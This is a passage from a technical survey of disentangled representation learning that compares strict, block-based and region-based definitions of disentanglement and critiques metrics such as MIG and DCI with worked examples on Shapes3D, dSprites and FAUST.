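Many models pursue a strict code indirectly, by making the latent dimensions independent. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE (Chen and colleagues) penalise total correlation, which measures how far the dimensions are from independence and is zero when they are independent. But independent dimensions can still share a factor. Suppose an object has four equally likely colours, and the code stores them as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Knowing the first number does not help predict the second, so the total correlation is zero, yet colour takes up two dimensions. A code that numbers the colours from 1 to 4 in one dimension also has zero total correlation, so the penalty does not favour it over the two-dimensional code.

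Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) named this outcome factor disintegration in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, while trying to fix a different problem. FactorVAE applies its penalty to random samples from the encoder's clouds, but researchers usually use the mean of each cloud as the code, and the dimensions of the means can remain strongly dependent when those of the samples are not. Their model, RTC-VAE, also penalizes the spread of the clouds to bring samples and means close together. This made the dimensions of the mean code nearly independent, but some factors still split.

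In one RTC-VAE trained on Shapes3D, two nearly uncorrelated dimensions (correlation 0.017) both encoded the object's hue, explaining 23% and 17% of its variation. SAP scores each factor by the gap between the two dimensions that best predict it, then averages the scores. Hue scored only 0.06, while orientation scored 0.97 because it stayed in one dimension, which explained 97% of its variation. Cheng and colleagues also saw splitting in DIP-VAE-I, where pairs of dimensions shared the wall hue and the floor hue. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation that the model's SAP was low on dSprites because it spread factors over its spare dimensions.

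All these examples of splitting involve hue, which is circular. Cheng and colleagues treat it as a one-dimensional factor running from 0 to 1, but the proof for the arrow suggests that a second dimension may be useful. Orientation in Shapes3D covers only part of a turn, so it can fit on a line. Some disintegration may therefore be a reasonable response to a circular factor, though the four-colour code shows that it can happen without one.

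Cheng and colleagues think disintegration is probably undesirable because it uses more dimensions than necessary. Disintegration is a weakness of independence as a training goal.

### Do stricter codes help later tasks?

A strict code might be worth its difficulties if it made later tasks easier. The largest test of this is the 14,000-model study by Locatello and colleagues, which covered six kinds of model with six settings each and 50 random seeds. They trained logistic regression and ensembles of decision trees to predict the true factors from the code, using 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

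Most disentanglement scores rose with the predictors' accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D. On other datasets, such as Cars3D, the relationship was weak or absent. Even where it held, the cause is uncertain, because some scores partly measure how much information a code contains, and more information makes prediction easier however that information is arranged.

They measured how well predictors learn from few examples by dividing each predictor's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. This ratio did not reliably rise with a model's disentanglement score. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where decision trees did somewhat better with few examples when DCI or MIG was high. A bad code can also have a high ratio, because some models had high ratios only because their predictors did poorly with 10,000 examples as well.

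Valenti and Bacciu cite the 2019 conference version of this study for a stronger claim, that imposing strict disentanglement "can actually damage the overall performance on downstream tasks". The extended version does not support that claim. It reports no reliable gain in efficiency and some positive correlations with accuracy, but it does not find that disentanglement itself does harm. Locatello and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from their negative result, because their models did not disentangle reliably. The type of model explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and model type and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed.

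Valenti and Bacciu make a better argument elsewhere in their paper. They point out that the β-VAE gains disentanglement but reconstructs its inputs less accurately, and they say this hampers later tasks. A code that has dropped an object's rotation cannot help a task that needs it. But the loss comes from the pressure to limit how much information the code holds, and a model that kept all the factors in separate dimensions would not have this problem.

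Locatello and colleagues mention studies in which disentangled codes did help with abstract visual reasoning and with limiting the effect of a sensitive attribute on predictions. They note that these benefits depend on particular notions of disentanglement, such as those measured by DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score. Both metrics mainly test modularity, so the benefits are not evidence for keeping each factor in one dimension.

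The best evidence for the strict rule comes from Mahon and colleagues, who compared disentanglement scores with a classifier's accuracy on new combinations of shape and size. Their own score, which measures how well a single dimension predicts each factor, had a correlation of 0.85 with that accuracy across all datasets, compared with 0.57 for MIG. On Shapes3D alone, the correlation was 0.82 for DCI completeness, which measures compactness, and 0.47 for DCI disentanglement. These figures suggest that compact codes generalise better. However, the models performed near chance on the other two datasets, so the within-dataset evidence comes from Shapes3D, and a correlation across a handful of model types cannot show that compactness caused the improvement.

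### Fault tolerance

If one dimension holds everything about a factor, losing that dimension means losing the factor. Early neural network researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, saw an advantage in spreading information over many units because the network could then better withstand such losses. The brain also tolerates damage well. Mahon and colleagues argue that strict disentanglement conflicts with this robustness and so may not always be desirable.

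To measure the conflict between strict disentanglement and robustness, one study found the dimension that best represented each factor, removed it, and trained a new classifier on the others. For a β-VAE on Shapes3D, average accuracy was 99.8% with all dimensions, and removing the best one lowered it by only 8 points. The drop was about 20 points from 91% on MPI3D and 40 points from 89% on dSprites. In a strict code, the removal would eliminate almost all the accuracy above chance. These supposedly disentangled models were fairly robust because they were still entangled, with information about a factor spread over several dimensions.

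A code can also be robust without entanglement. It could store shape in three dimensions that hold nothing else, and it would still encode shape after losing any one of them. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which neurons in the same group repeat information and different groups hold different information, so no single neuron is critical. The paper also measures each neuron's vulnerability, which is how much access to some information depends on that neuron alone. Vulnerability predicted how much accuracy a classifier lost when the researchers removed the neuron. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, lowered vulnerability and made the network more resistant to later removals.

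Fault tolerance is therefore an argument against compactness but not against modularity. How much it matters depends on the use. Coordinates in ordinary software rarely fail, but someone who prunes a network or edits one coordinate of a code may care a great deal about how much depends on each coordinate.

### Objections to separating factors at all

Giving a factor a block of dimensions answers the objections from circles, body pose and fault tolerance, provided the block holds nothing else. Such blocks are also compatible with factor disintegration and with Ridgeway and Mozer's point about training. But the die example shows that no code can separate the three axes of rotation from one another, though orientation can still be separated from colour and shape. Using blocks instead of single dimensions also leaves open whether a model can find the true factors from data alone, especially when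 they are correlated.

In *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove that no continuous encoder can put a transformation such as rotation or translation in one block, however many dimensions that block has, and everything else about the image in another, for all possible images. Their simplest example is a picture of three pixels that shifts sideways, with the last pixel moving round to the front. Most pictures look different in each of the three positions, so the position block must take three values, the same three for every picture. But an all-black picture looks the same after every shift, so it has only one code, which cannot match all three values.

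Symmetric shapes cause similar trouble to blank pictures. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120°. If one corner has a tiny nick, the images before and after the turn differ very slightly, but their rotation codes must be clearly different. The encoder's output therefore has to change abruptly near every symmetric image.

Bouchacourt and colleagues tested whether models give rotation its own dimension, using handwritten digits turned to ten angles. When all the digits were 4s, a β-VAE and two related models each had a dimension that roughly controlled rotation. With all ten digits, the models mixed rotation with shape and spread its effects beyond a small group of dimensions. They then trained an autoencoder that received the true angle of each turn and reserved two dimensions for rotation, which worked for some digits and failed for others. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes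 in every orientation, this autoencoder often drew a generic shape instead of the right one.

An alternative to giving each factor its own dimension is to let each kind of transformation act on the whole latent code through its own operation. Each factor then has a separate operation, but no factor has its own part of the code.

How strongly this counts against blocks depends on the images. The theorem covers every possible picture, including blank and perfectly symmetric ones, but a collection of clearly asymmetric objects can avoid the exact contradiction. Bouchacourt and colleagues also accept that a larger model with more training might separate pose from shape in their experiments, at least approximately. For nearly symmetric shapes, even that model's encoder would have to react sharply to tiny details.

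## Can a factor fill several dimensions and still be separate?

A factor can fill several dimensions and still be separate if no other factor affects those dimensions. In the block version of weak disentanglement, the latent dimensions fall into groups, and each group holds one factor and nothing else. An object's width might need one dimension, its orientation two, and a person's pose dozens. If B(k) is the block for factor v<sub>k</sub>, then

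z<sub>B(k)</sub> = h<sub>k</sub>(v<sub>k</sub>) for every k

Here h<sub>k</sub> is a one-to-one function, so different values of the factor always give different numbers in the block. When every block has one dimension, this rule is the same as the strict one. Code C, the three-dimensional code for the six coloured shapes, meets the looser rule. Its colour block is (1, 0) for red, (0, 0) for yellow and (0, 1) for blue, and its shape block is a single number.

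A test of whether a block is free of information about other factors has to look at all its dimensions together. Suppose the colour block contains two extra numbers. The first is a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The second repeats the flip if the picture shows a square and reverses it if the picture shows a circle. Each number is 0 half the time and 1 half the time for both shapes, so neither number on its own carries any information about shape. But the two match for squares and differ for circles, so together they reveal the shape exactly. Mahon and colleagues use this pattern, known as XOR, to show that most disentanglement scores miss information spread over several dimensions.

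### Blocks defined by transformations

In 2018 Higgins and colleagues gave a formal definition of disentanglement that allows blocks of any number of latent dimensions. It starts from transformations of an object, such as moving right or changing colour, instead of a list of factors. Transformations that can be combined and undone form a group. Some groups split into subgroups, so that every transformation is a unique combination of one from each subgroup and the order doesn't matter. For example, the group of movements and colour changes splits into one subgroup for movement and one for colour.

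Let w be a state of the world, f(w) its code and g a transformation. The code has to follow the world:

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

On the left, the transformation happens in the world and the encoder then processes the result. On the right, the encoder processes the original state and a matching operation then changes the code. The two results must be equal. The representation is disentangled if the latent space also splits into subspaces that each change under only one subgroup.

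The 2018 definition does not limit how many dimensions a subspace can have. It also allows subspaces that lie at an angle to the coordinate axes, which makes it looser than the block rule above. Code B, the rotated code for the six shapes, fails the strict rule but meets the 2018 definition, because colour changes move the code along one diagonal and shape changes move it along the other. A code that gives every image the same numbers also meets the definition, because it never changes. The definition is therefore useful only if different states are also required to have different codes.

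Training rarely enforces the definition directly. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods have no access to the true factors, so they usually enforce conditions that are necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. The task is easier when a model can observe actions. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) describes a network that predicts how a situation changes after an action. The designer lists the coordinates that each action should leave unchanged, and training penalises any predicted change in them. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) instead has the model learn which parts of the code a transformation changes.

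### The grid world as three circles

Higgins and colleagues illustrate the definition with their grid world, in which horizontal position, vertical position and colour all wrap around. Each factor has N values, so there are N³ states. The code they propose is

f(x, y, c) = (e<sup>2πix/N</sup>, e<sup>2πiy/N</sup>, e<sup>2πic/N</sup>)

Each term is a complex number on a circle of radius 1, so it consists of two real numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle. The code therefore has six real dimensions, two for each factor.

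With N = 4, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The table starts with an object of colour 1 in column 3, row 0, and applies one change at a time to that state.

| State | Column pair | Row pair | Colour pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| after moving right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| after moving up | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
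| after one colour step | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Each change affects one pair and leaves the other two unchanged. The move to the right takes the object off the edge and back to column 0, but it needs no special treatment because every step is a quarter turn, which replaces a pair (a, b) with (−b, a). If the code stored the column as a single number from 0 to 3, moving right would add 1 in three cases and subtract 3 in the fourth.

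The quarter turn is a linear operation, so Higgins and colleagues call this a linear disentangled representation. They expect an agent with such a code could learn the effects of its actions more efficiently, because one small matrix describes each action everywhere on the grid. They built this code by hand, but their trained model did not learn it.

Rotman, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus*, trained a model whose latent space is built as a product of circles. For each circle, the encoder produces two Gaussian numbers, and the model scales the pair to length one to get a point on the circle. On images of teapots that varied in five factors (two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue), a version with six circles scored 0.67 for DCI disentanglement and 0.59 for completeness. Only the horizontal viewing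 angle goes all the way round, so a circular representation was a design choice that was unnecessary for most of the factors.

These scores count each circle's angle as one latent dimension, although the model stores it as two numbers. A designer who knows which dimensions form a block can avoid the usual penalty for using several dimensions for one factor by counting each block as a single dimension.

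### The choice of transformations

Whether a code is disentangled in this sense depends on how we split the group. Position, for example, can count as one factor or two. Under a less natural split, even a code that mixes colour with position can count as disentangled.

An object in the earlier four-column grid can be encoded as two numbers, its column minus its colour (counting in a cycle of four) and its colour. An object in column 3 with colour 1 gets the code (2, 1). Moving it right changes the code to (3, 1). Moving it right and changing its colour by one step, as a single action, changes the code from (2, 1) to (2, 2). Each of these two transformations changes only one number, and together they can produce every movement and colour change. So the code is disentangled with respect to this pair of transformations. But changing the colour alone alters both numbers, from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

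Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such splits exist but call them unnatural. They assume that the structure of the world favours a natural split, and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting and noticing that some properties stay the same when others change. They leave open how a learning algorithm would do this. Their definition settles whether a factor may have several dimensions, but it doesn't specify what the factors are.

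### Learning blocks from pairs of images

Fumero, Cosmo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection*, proposed a way to learn the blocks and their sizes. They assume that the data lie near a smooth surface that is a product of simpler ones, one for each factor. For example, the surface of a ring doughnut is a product of two circles, because one angle around the hole and another around the tube fix each point on it. A code is disentangled if changing one factor changes the code in exactly one of the matching parts of the latent space.

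The training data are pairs of images that differ in one randomly chosen, unlabeled factor. An encoder turns each image into an intermediate code of d numbers, which may be entangled. Then k small networks, called projectors, each convert this code into another vector of d numbers, and training pushes these vectors to have their nonzero entries in different positions. With d = 4 and two projectors, the results might be (0.8, −0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.1, 0.4). Their sum, (0.8, −0.3, 1.1, 0.4), holds both blocks side by side, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. The designer sets only d and an upper limit on the number of blocks.

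Training minimises the reconstruction error plus four penalties:

- The sparsity penalty multiplies each block's vector, entry by entry, by the sum of the others and adds up the absolute values. It is zero when no position belongs to two blocks.
- The distance penalty compares the two images of a pair within every block. The block in which they differ most is taken as the one that holds the changed factor. Training pushes the two codes apart in that block, up to a fixed margin, and pulls them together in all the others.
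- The consistency penalty combines one block from the first image with the remaining blocks from the second, decodes the mixture and encodes the result again. The block from the first image should come back unchanged.
- The balance penalty keeps the choice of changed block evenly spread, so that one block does not absorb every factor.

The distance penalty depends on an estimate computed from the model's own code, which is meaningless at the start of training. Fumero and colleagues therefore use only the reconstruction error for the first 20% of training, then phase in the other terms gradually. The balance penalty fades out once the rest are at full strength. In one test on Shapes3D with a fixed random seed, removing the balance penalty lowered DCI disentanglement from 96% to 77% and MIG from 81% to 48%.

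With ten blocks available on Shapes3D, six stayed active, matching the number of factors, and the other four collapsed to a point. Performance dropped only slightly when the images in a pair differed in several factors and shared at least one. On Shapes3D, the block model scored higher on DCI disentanglement (99.0%) than Ada-GVAE (94.6%), the model with one dimension per factor that Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained on pairs. On Cars3D it scored lower, with 48.9% against 54.0%.

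### Adapting MIG to blocks

Because MIG gives low scores to factors that fill blocks, Fumero and colleagues proposed two versions that compare whole blocks instead of single dimensions.

MIG-PCA reduces each block to a single number before computing MIG. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the points in the block vary most, then records each point's position along that direction. MIG-KM uses k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. An image's cluster becomes a label for the whole block, and MIG-KM measures how much information the label carries about each factor.

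Code C and the four-direction arrow show the difference. The arrow's code is its sine and cosine, which earned an ordinary MIG of 0.

| Code | MIG | MIG-PCA | MIG-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one dimension per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: colour in two dimensions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow as sine and cosine | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

In Code C, the three colours lie at different positions along the main axis of their block, so PCA keeps them apart. The arrow's four points are spread equally in all directions, so no axis is the main one for PCA to pick. The table is based on the assumption that it picks the sine axis. The arrows at 0° and 180° then get the same value, and PCA keeps only 1.5 of the 2 bits. With four clusters, k-means gives each arrow direction its own label. MIG-KM therefore suits curved factors better, as Fumero and colleagues also argue.

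Both versions keep the weakness of MIG that Code D exposed, since a single block that holds every factor can still score 1. The results on image datasets are also hard to interpret. On Shapes3D, the block versions gave the model higher scores than ordinary MIG did (73.5% and 69.2% against 63.7%). On dSprites, Cars3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys), they gave lower scores. The scores were also almost identical across these three datasets, at about 26% for MIG, 21% for MIG-PCA and 18% for MIG-KM, which is odd for such different images.

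Two other papers adapt MIG differently. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (2019) compares the information in a factor's whole block with the information in each single dimension outside it. *DisUnknown* (2021) uses the most informative single coordinate in each block. With the normalisation used above, this gives Code C a score of about 0.79, compared with 0.5 under ordinary MIG and 1 under MIG-KM.

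*DisUnknown* avoids measuring whole blocks because the results can be misleading when there are many dimensions and few images. The images are then so spread out that almost every one has a neighbourhood to itself, and the code appears to identify each image, and hence its factors, exactly. Even an encoder with random weights can seem to carry nearly all the information about a factor.

### Pose and identity in body scans

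Fumero and colleagues tested larger blocks mainly on FAUST, a set of 100 three-dimensional scans of ten people, each in the same ten poses. The two factors are pose and identity, and standard body models describe each with dozens of numbers. The researchers fixed the number of blocks at two and increased the latent space from 2 to 16 dimensions.

| | 2 dimensions | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
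| MIG, Ada-GVAE | 15.1% | 11.1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| MIG, block model | 18.2% | 4.39% | 3.08% | 2.68% |
| MIG-KM, block model | none given | 10.6% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Reconstruction error, Ada-GVAE | 0.00722 | 0.00511 | 0.00339 | 0.00330 |
| Reconstruction error, block model | 0.00256 | 0.00204 | 0.00124 | 0.00126 |

As the block model's latent space grows, ordinary MIG collapses, MIG-KM stays near 10%, and the reconstruction error halves. Fumero and colleagues conclude that larger blocks do not harm disentanglement, and that the error falls faster than with one dimension per factor.

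The table does not support the claim about speed. Ada-GVAE's error fell by 54% and the block model's by 51%, so extra dimensions helped both models about equally. The block model was more accurate at every size, but it already led with two dimensions, when two active blocks have only one dimension each. Something other than block size must explain most of the lead. One possibility is that Ada-GVAE is a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its codes, and the block model is not.

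The evidence on disentanglement is also weak. A code that fully separated pose from identity should have a MIG-KM near 100%, and the same model reached 69% on Shapes3D. Here MIG-KM held steady at 10%, so separation was about equally poor at 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. The table has no MIG-KM for two dimensions, one per block, so it doesn't show whether larger blocks helped or hurt. MIG-KM and MIG measure nearly the same thing when each block has one dimension, so the missing value might be close to 18%, in which case separation got worse as the blocks grew. The table also has no MIG-KM for Ada-GVAE, so it cannot show that the block model separates the factors better than Ada-GVAE does.

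A hundred scans is also a small sample for this measurement. If we sort them at random into ten equal clusters, the clusters appear to carry about 0.7 bits of information about pose on average, out of a possible 3.3 bits. Subtracting one block's score from the other's removes most of this error, but the difference between 10.6% and 9.5% could easily be due to chance.

The decoded bodies are better evidence than the scores. Fumero and colleagues gradually changed one block from one person's scan to another's while holding the other block fixed. At both 2 and 16 dimensions, pose and identity changed separately, and the larger code kept finer details of the body. In a similar test on dSprites, they treated horizontal and vertical position as one two-dimensional factor. Ada-GVAE and the block model had almost the same MIG, 50.2% and 49.3%, but the block model moved the shape more smoothly. These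 examples suggest that blocks can improve a code in ways that MIG does not detect, although they are only a few selected pictures.

### The case for keeping the strict rule

Mahon and colleagues doubt that weak disentanglement has much advantage over an entangled code. They object that it requires searching through groups of dimensions, and the number of groups grows from 1,023 for ten dimensions to more than a million for twenty. They also argue that any one dimension in a group is hard to interpret, and that it is unclear how to measure weak disentanglement.

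The search takes fewer comparisons if every dimension is informative by itself. With ten dimensions and five factors, comparing each dimension with each factor would take 50 comparisons and sort the dimensions into blocks. Only patterns like the coin flip, in which dimensions carry information jointly, require a search through larger groups.

Fixing the blocks before training makes the search unnecessary. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (Awiszus, Ackermann and Rosenhahn, 2019) does this for photographs of faces. It reserves 512 dimensions for the background and hair, 256 for the face, and 128 each for the eyebrows, eyes and mouth. During training, the model replaces one block of a face's code with the same block from another face. A penalty, computed with masks that mark the regions, then pushes the swapped region of the decoded image to match the second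 face and the rest to match the first.

A second penalty makes the five blocks easier to tell apart by training a classifier to recognise which block a set of numbers came from. Without this penalty, traces of one person's hair appeared in the other person's picture. The finished model can give one person another's mouth or eyes, but when it removes a fringe, it fails to fill in the forehead underneath.

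Fixed blocks require prior knowledge instead of a search. Awiszus and colleagues needed a labelled map of the face regions for training, and their blocks separate regions but not all factors, so eye colour and eye shape share the eye block. If the designer's division does not match the factors, the blocks will not either. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) splits speech into frequency bands and gives each band its own subspace. The subspaces became specific to single factors only when the factors lay in different frequency bands.

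A model can also learn the grouping without labels. Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, trained a VAE that sorts images into clusters and latent dimensions into groups at the same time. Within any one cluster of images, all the dimensions in a group follow the same Gaussian distribution. The designer sets only an upper limit on the number of groups.

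On Shapes3D, with 15 latent dimensions and at most six groups, one group controlled only orientation, and another, which had two dimensions, controlled only wall colour. A third group held scale and a fourth was unused, but a fifth mixed object colour, object shape and floor colour.

The model scored 0.90 on DCI disentanglement, where the best competitor scored 0.85, but 0.45 on MIG, where the best competitor scored 0.62. Essalih and colleagues attribute this pattern to the model's use of blocks of several dimensions, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement. However, the 0.90 does not show that the blocks are right, because a block can mix three factors even if each of its dimensions follows only one.

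The objection about single dimensions is harder to answer. In the grid world, the cosine and sine together give a readable angle, although neither does alone. A block of 128 numbers for a mouth has no such simple reading. People can swap the block, compare it with another mouth's or train a classifier on it, but they can't inspect it one number at a time, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to label individual dimensions.

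Mahon and colleagues are still right about measurement. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) notes that no standard score exists for disentanglement in general, and the different versions of MIG show that the problem is worse for blocks. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* avoids computing mutual information. Instead, it changes one unit of the code, which may be a whole vector, decodes the result into an image and uses a classifier to see which factors changed. This tests a block directly, but the result depends on the decoder and classifier as well as the code.

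Mahon and colleagues also tested whether blocks help with new combinations of familiar features. On a scale where 0 is the level of guessing, MTD, the model with full labels and a reserved block for each factor, had almost perfect scores of 95 to 100 on ordinary test images. When the test images paired shapes and sizes in combinations missing from training, it scored 0 for shape on dSprites, 0 on Shapes3D and 23 on MPI3D, and 0.5 or lower for size on all three.

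On Shapes3D the β-VAE, trained without labels, did far better on both factors and reached 68 for size. So reserved blocks and full labels were not enough to make the factors separable on new pairings. The labels may even be part of the problem, since training a network to get them right on familiar pairings does not ensure that it places unfamiliar ones sensibly. But the result is clearer evidence against MTD than against blocks in general, because MTD was the only block model with reserved, labelled dimensions in the test, and it trained for 10 passes through the data, while some of the others trained for 100.

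### Factors with no dimensions of their own

Holographic reduced representations spread each factor over every dimension of the code but keep the factors separate, because a key can recover each one. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, trained an autoencoder that produces such codes without labels. An earlier paper, *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, used a similar idea but needed pairs of images that differed in one factor.

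The method combines a key vector s with a value vector v of the same length by circular convolution, written ⊗. Entry k of the result is

(s ⊗ v)<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> s<sub>j</sub> v<sub>k−j</sub>

where the positions wrap around at the end of the vector. For example, (1, 2, 3) ⊗ (0, 1, 1) = (5, 4, 3). If only the first entry of the value changes, from 0 to 1, the result becomes (6, 6, 6), and all three numbers are different. The code for an image is the sum of m such combinations:

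z = s<sub>1</sub> ⊗ v<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>m</sub> ⊗ v<sub>m</sub>

Each key and its value form a slot. Ideally, one key stands for colour and its value for red, while another key stands for shape and its value for circle. Combining z with an approximate inverse of the colour key returns a noisy version of the value for red, because the keys are long random vectors nearly at right angles to one another.

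The keys never change during training. The encoder produces z. The model unbinds z with each key, passes each result through a small network that reduces the noise, and replaces the output with the nearest vector from a learned list of values, called a codebook. It then rebuilds z from these values, and the decoder generates the image.

This code breaks the block rule because changing any factor can alter every coordinate. It also falls outside the definition of Higgins and colleagues if the values can be any vectors of the full length. Each slot would then need a subspace as large as the whole latent space, which can't hold m of these without overlap. The separation is therefore only approximate, and it gets worse as slots are added, because each recovered value contains noise from all the others.

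Velasquez Olivera and colleagues calculate that the signal in a recovered value is 1/m as strong as the noise. From this they derive an upper limit on the information that the code can carry about the image. With d numbers in the code and k vectors in the codebook, it is the smaller of

m · (d/2) · log(1 + 1/m) and m · log k

If d is 1,000, the left-hand limit is 347 nats for one slot, 474 for nine and 498 for a hundred, and it can never exceed 500. Each slot's share drops from 347 nats to 53 and then to 5, so adding slots beyond a modest number mostly divides the same capacity into noisier parts. The researchers used one and a half times as many slots as factors, which gives nine for Shapes3D.

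The holographic model was compared with four others on four datasets using InfoMEC, a set of information-based scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. Averaged over the datasets, it scored 0.68 for modularity, and the next best, QLAE, which also uses discrete values, scored 0.65. For compactness it scored 0.54, against 0.51 for β-TCVAE. Its lead in modularity was larger on Shapes3D, 0.85 against 0.77, but QLAE was ahead on MPI3D, 0.56 to 0.51. These scores are informative only if a whole slot counts as one unit of the code, because the sum would look entangled if scored coordinate by coordinate.

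Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also swapped single slots between the codes of two images and decoded the results. Most swaps changed only one factor, and they had fewer side effects than swaps in QLAE. When noise was added to the codes, images decoded by the holographic model stayed recognisable at levels that ruined those from β-VAE, β-TCVAE and QLAE. VQ-VAE, which has a codebook but no keys, did almost as well, so most of this robustness probably comes from the codebook.

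They also prove that the noise in different slots is nearly independent when the code is long. That helps explain why changing one slot has little effect on the others, but it does not guarantee that a slot will hold colour and not a mixture of colour and shape. They call their theory a partial explanation and leave for future work the test that MTD failed, handling combinations of factors absent from training.

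## What does it mean for factors to occupy regions of latent space?

In the region version of weak disentanglement, a factor's value depends only on where a code lies in the latent space. Like a holographic code, this version reserves no dimensions for individual factors, but unlike a holographic code, it doesn't need a key for each factor. Valenti and Bacciu developed this idea in two papers, published in May and September 2022, that define it differently.

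### One region per combination

In the May paper, Valenti and Bacciu call a representation weakly disentangled if the factors "are not encoded into specific separate dimensions". Each region of the latent space stands for one combination of factor values instead. The coloured shapes need six regions, one for red squares, one for yellow squares and so on. To find a picture's colour, a program checks which region its code falls in and looks that region up in a list. If the regions R do not overlap, the definition is

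z ∈ R<sub>(v₁, …, v<sub>K</sub>)</sub>

for the code z of any image with factor values v₁ to v<sub>K</sub>. Read literally, the quoted wording would exclude a strict code such as Code A. It makes more sense as a permission, so that factors may have their own dimensions but don't need them.

The researcher chooses which factors define the regions, and the others are nuisances that may vary freely inside a region. For Shapes3D, Valenti and Bacciu chose the object's colour, its shape and three values of its scale, which gives 120 regions. Each region covers 1,500 combinations of floor colour, wall colour and orientation.

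This definition suits factors that no code can separate. Quarter turns can put a die in 24 orientations, and each orientation can have its own region. Tipping and spinning the die are then two ways of moving between regions. Their order matters, but this causes no problem.

The space between regions has no assigned meaning. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, analysed a simplified VAE in which all images in a class are identical. Where the latent codes of two classes overlap, the optimal decoder outputs a weighted average of their images. Halfway between red squares and blue circles, it would output a faint red square overlaid with a faint blue circle. Valenti and Bacciu's model can leave a code unclassified if it is improbable under every region.

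The name "weak disentanglement" is ambiguous in other work too. In *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024), it means finding the causes behind the data without finding any causal links among them.

### One region per value

The number of combinations is a product, so it grows quickly. If every factor counted, Shapes3D would need 480,000 regions and dSprites 737,280. The May paper ended by suggesting a separate latent space for each factor, and Valenti and Bacciu (2022), in *Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement*, carried this out in September. Each factor now has a block of eight dimensions, and each of its values has a region inside that block:

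z<sub>B(k)</sub> ∈ R<sub>k, v<sub>k</sub></sub> for every k

The number of regions is now the sum of the factors' numbers of values instead of their product, so Shapes3D needs 57 regions and dSprites needs 113. The same labelled images can be used for every block, so the researcher does not need examples of every combination of factor values.

This is a different definition of weak disentanglement, although the September paper presents it as a better way to achieve weak disentanglement. The May definition has no blocks, and each region represents a whole combination. The September paper obscures the difference by describing the earlier work as encoding each factor, not each combination, in its own region.

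Falck, Zhang and colleagues had already used this layout in *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* (2021). They trained a VAE without labels to sort images into several sets of clusters at once, for example by digit and by handwriting style, with a block of dimensions for each set. They compared this with using one set of clusters to cover all combinations, and noted that some combinations may never occur in the data. A collection of handwritten digits might contain zeros and right-tilted digits but no right-tilted zeros.

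The two definitions differ on combinations missing from the training data. If the training pictures include no yellow circles, a code with one region per combination has no region for them, but a code with one region per value has a place for them where yellow's region in the colour block meets the circle's region in the shape block. The encoder may still put an unseen combination elsewhere, as it did in MTD, the model with labelled blocks that failed on new pairings of shape and size.

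### Four codes for the same six pictures

The table lists the codes for the six coloured shapes under each definition. Code A is the strict code and Code C is the block code from earlier sections. For Codes E and F, the table gives the centre of each region, and real codes would scatter around that centre with a spread of, say, 0.1. A vertical bar separates the colour block from the shape block.

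| Picture | Code A: strict | Code C: block | Code E: region per combination | Code F: region per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | (−1, −1) | (1, 0 \| 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0 \| 1, 1) |
| yellow square | (0, −1) | (0, 0 \| 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1 \| 1, 1) |
| blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 1 \| 0) | (1, 1) | (0, −2 \| 1, 1) |
| red circle | (−1, 1) | (1, 0 \| 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0 \| −2, 0) |
| yellow circle | (0, 1) | (0, 0 \| 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1 \| −2, 0) |
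| blue circle | (1, 1) | (0, 1 \| 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −2 \| −2, 0) |

The next table lists what each definition guarantees.

| Property | Strict | Block | Region per combination | Region per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors recoverable | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Modularity | yes | yes | no | not inside a region |
| Compactness | yes | no | no | no |
| A colour change moves the code the same way for every shape | yes | yes | no | yes, from centre to centre |
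| A place for unseen combinations | yes | yes | no | yes |

None of the four guarantees explicitness in the linear sense.

Code F is only partly modular because a region contains more than one point. Under the block rule, every red picture has exactly the same colour block. With one region per value, red squares could have the colour block (1.9, 0) and red circles (2.1, 0). Both points lie in red's region, so a program still reads the colour correctly, but the colour block now also reveals the shape.

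### Shuffling the regions

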